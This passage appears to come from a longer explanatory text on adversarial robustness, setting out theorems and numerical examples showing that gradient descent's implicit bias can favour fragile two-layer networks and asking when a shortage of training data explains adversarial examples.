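Many networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards some of them more than others, a tendency researchers call its implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this bias can favour fragile networks even when robust ones fit the data equally well.

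A version of their example with 10,000 dimensions shows why. There are 10,000 training points, half in each class. Each point has the value 100 in a coordinate of its own and zero in all the others. Two networks with one neuron per point both classify them correctly:

- In the robust network, a neuron switches on only when its coordinate exceeds 50. A change of ℓ2 length less than 50 cannot switch on a second neuron or reverse the answer.
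- In the fragile network, the neurons have half the weight and no threshold, so they respond to any positive value. An adversary adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class. Each neuron responds only slightly, but together they reverse the answer. The whole change has a length of only 2.8.

Both networks give the training points the same scores, but the fragile one has smaller parameters. With the usual loss functions, long training pushes a network towards solutions that separate the training points with small parameters, so it favours the fragile one. In a linear classifier, smaller weights for the same scores mean a wider margin around the inputs, which makes the classifier more robust. In a network with a hidden layer, small parameters and robustness can conflict.

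The theorem of Vardi and colleagues does not cover unlimited data. It requires fewer training examples than dimensions, and it proves fragility only at the training points. But they found the same effect in experiments with up to about 30 times as many examples as dimensions. A single small change, added or subtracted according to the class, reversed the network's classification of at least 92% of the training points, and the network's width made almost no difference.

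Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions for data in which each class consists of several Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another. A two-layer network trained until it fits such data will be accurate on new inputs but vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though a robust two-layer network exists.

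Suppose the data form 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres at a distance of 100 from the origin and noise of size 0.01 in each coordinate. The centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that finds the nearest one withstands changes of length up to about 70. Another classifier adds up the centres of one class, subtracts those of the other, and uses the result as its weights. It is just as accurate, but a change of length 20 fools it, because the adversary can move the input slightly towards every centre of the opposite class at once. With four times as many clusters, a change of length 10 is enough. Frei and colleagues prove that trained networks have the same weakness, up to a constant factor.

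For these numbers, their theorem covers training sets from about 2,100 to about 54 million examples, at 99% confidence. It has an upper limit because, in an enormous sample, a few inputs would be so far from their own cluster that they would have the same effect as wrong labels. With noise of size 1, the theorem would apply only in far more than 10,000 dimensions. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be robust on the same data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the network's fragility.

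Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent step by step on similar data, with cluster centres exactly at right angles. They prove that each hidden neuron ends up with weights close to an average of cluster centres, much like the second classifier in the example. They also show that robustness can be improved without additional inputs. If the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class, a two-layer network learns to recognize each cluster separately, and the resulting two-class classifier is as robust as possible. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. More examples with class labels alone would not solve the problem, though one could still call it a shortage of data of another kind, since each label carries too little information.

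All of these proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer and data in tidy clusters, so they show that gradient descent can have this bias, but not that it does on photographs. Even in such simple settings, the bias is not universal. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper titled *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. GMMs are mixtures of Gaussian clusters, here with centres at right angles, as in the work of Li and colleagues. Both results can hold only if they differ in some other assumption, such as the type of neuron or the size of the noise. If so, a change to the network or its training might remove the bias without more data.

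### What a shortage of data can still explain

A shortage of data remains a good explanation for adversarial examples when the learner would find a robust classifier with more examples. The ellipsoid network on the spheres is the clearest case, and the averaging learner in the Gaussian model is another.

Too little training data may also explain why the kernel machine, though fairly robust, was still easier to fool than the optimal classifier on the artificial faces. More examples might narrow that gap, but Richardson and Weiss reported the effect of additional data only for convolutional networks. Similarly, adversarial training on photographs, which trains models directly for robustness, works better with more pictures.

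By contrast, the convolutional networks trained on the same faces already had enough examples for another method to learn a much more robust classifier, and more examples made no significant difference. More data can help networks like these only after the way they learn changes.
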